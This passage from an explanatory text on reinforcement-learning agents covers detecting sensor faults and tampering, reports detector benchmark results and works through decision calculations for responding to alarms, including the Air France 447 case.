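The newest comparisons of detectors use natural faults. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. They measured how often a detector scored a step with a fault higher than a normal step; guessing would give 50%. The best detector reached 99.9% for sensor noise and 99.8% for readings that drop to zero, but only 69.7% for delayed readings. A delayed reading was correct a moment ago, so it looks plausible on its own.

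In a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researchers compared 15 detectors on six tasks and four kinds of fault. The best average, 95.8%, came from a detector that predicts each change of state both forwards and backwards in time, compares the result with what is normal at that point in an episode, and averages over 20 steps. PEDM averaged 91.7%. When set to detect 95% of the steps with a fault, the new detector raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps and PEDM on 22%. A simpler version that predicts only forwards did about as well and responded slightly sooner, so the researchers recommend it.

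They also found a flaw in the common practice of testing detectors by comparing scores before and after a fault within one episode. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault in episodes that had none, because their scores change as an episode goes on. The figures above come from comparing each step with the same step of a fault-free episode, which avoids this problem.

None of these tests included an adversary. But PEDM responded to sensor noise in these tests and to standard attacks in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, so its alarm does not distinguish between the two. An alarm does not even establish that the observations are wrong, because one of the four faults was a stuck actuator, where the readings are correct but the machine fails to carry out its commands.

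### What to do after an alarm

If one sensor is faulty, the agent can give it less weight or replace it. In the three-sensor example, leaving out sensor C raises the standard deviation of the average only from 0.58 to 0.71 metres.

If someone may be tampering with the readings, discarding the one that disagrees with the rest is not enough, because whoever altered it may have altered others that pass through the same cable or computer. The agent should then distrust all readings that pass through it and rely on sensors with a separate connection, or switch to an action that is safe whatever the readings are. Xue and colleagues warn that confusing a fault with an attack can lead to a response that makes the damage worse.

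The agent often doesn't need to know which it is. Suppose the car by the wall removes a suspect reading, and the remaining sensors make it 99% likely that the car is past the end. Turning is then worth 8.9 and driving on is worth 6. Let q be the probability that someone has falsified the remaining readings too and the car is still alongside the wall. Turning is better only if

8.9(1 − q) − 100q > 6,

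which requires q to be below about 2.7%. Above that, the car should drive on, and it does not need a more exact estimate of q. If driving on were worth −40 instead, turning would be better until q reached about 45%, so it would matter much more whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

The immediate response is also the same for a fault and for tampering if the error is too small to change the agent's action, or if a trusted independent sensor can replace all the doubtful ones.

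A safe action is not always available. A car can usually slow down, but a drone at speed cannot simply stop. Frequent false alarms cause needless shutdowns and, as Mittag and colleagues note, lead operators to ignore the warnings. An attacker who only wants to stop a robot could do so by setting off its alarm.

Handing control to a person can also fail. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice in the airspeed sensors made their readings inconsistent. Gupta and Yang describe how the aircraft's computer detected the inconsistency and alerted the pilots to take over from the autopilot. The pilots then put the aircraft into a deep stall from which they could not recover, and everyone on board died.

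Once the machine is safe, the cause matters again, because replacing the GPS receiver will not stop an attacker who controls its cable. Records of past errors can help if the true positions are known by then. Natural errors do not depend on the policy, so they should be about as common where they are harmless as where they cause a crash. If natural errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance that ten errors near walls would all push the car towards a crash would be about one in a thousand. A constant bias could produce the same pattern, so an investigator would also have to check whether the readings were off in the same direction on open roads.
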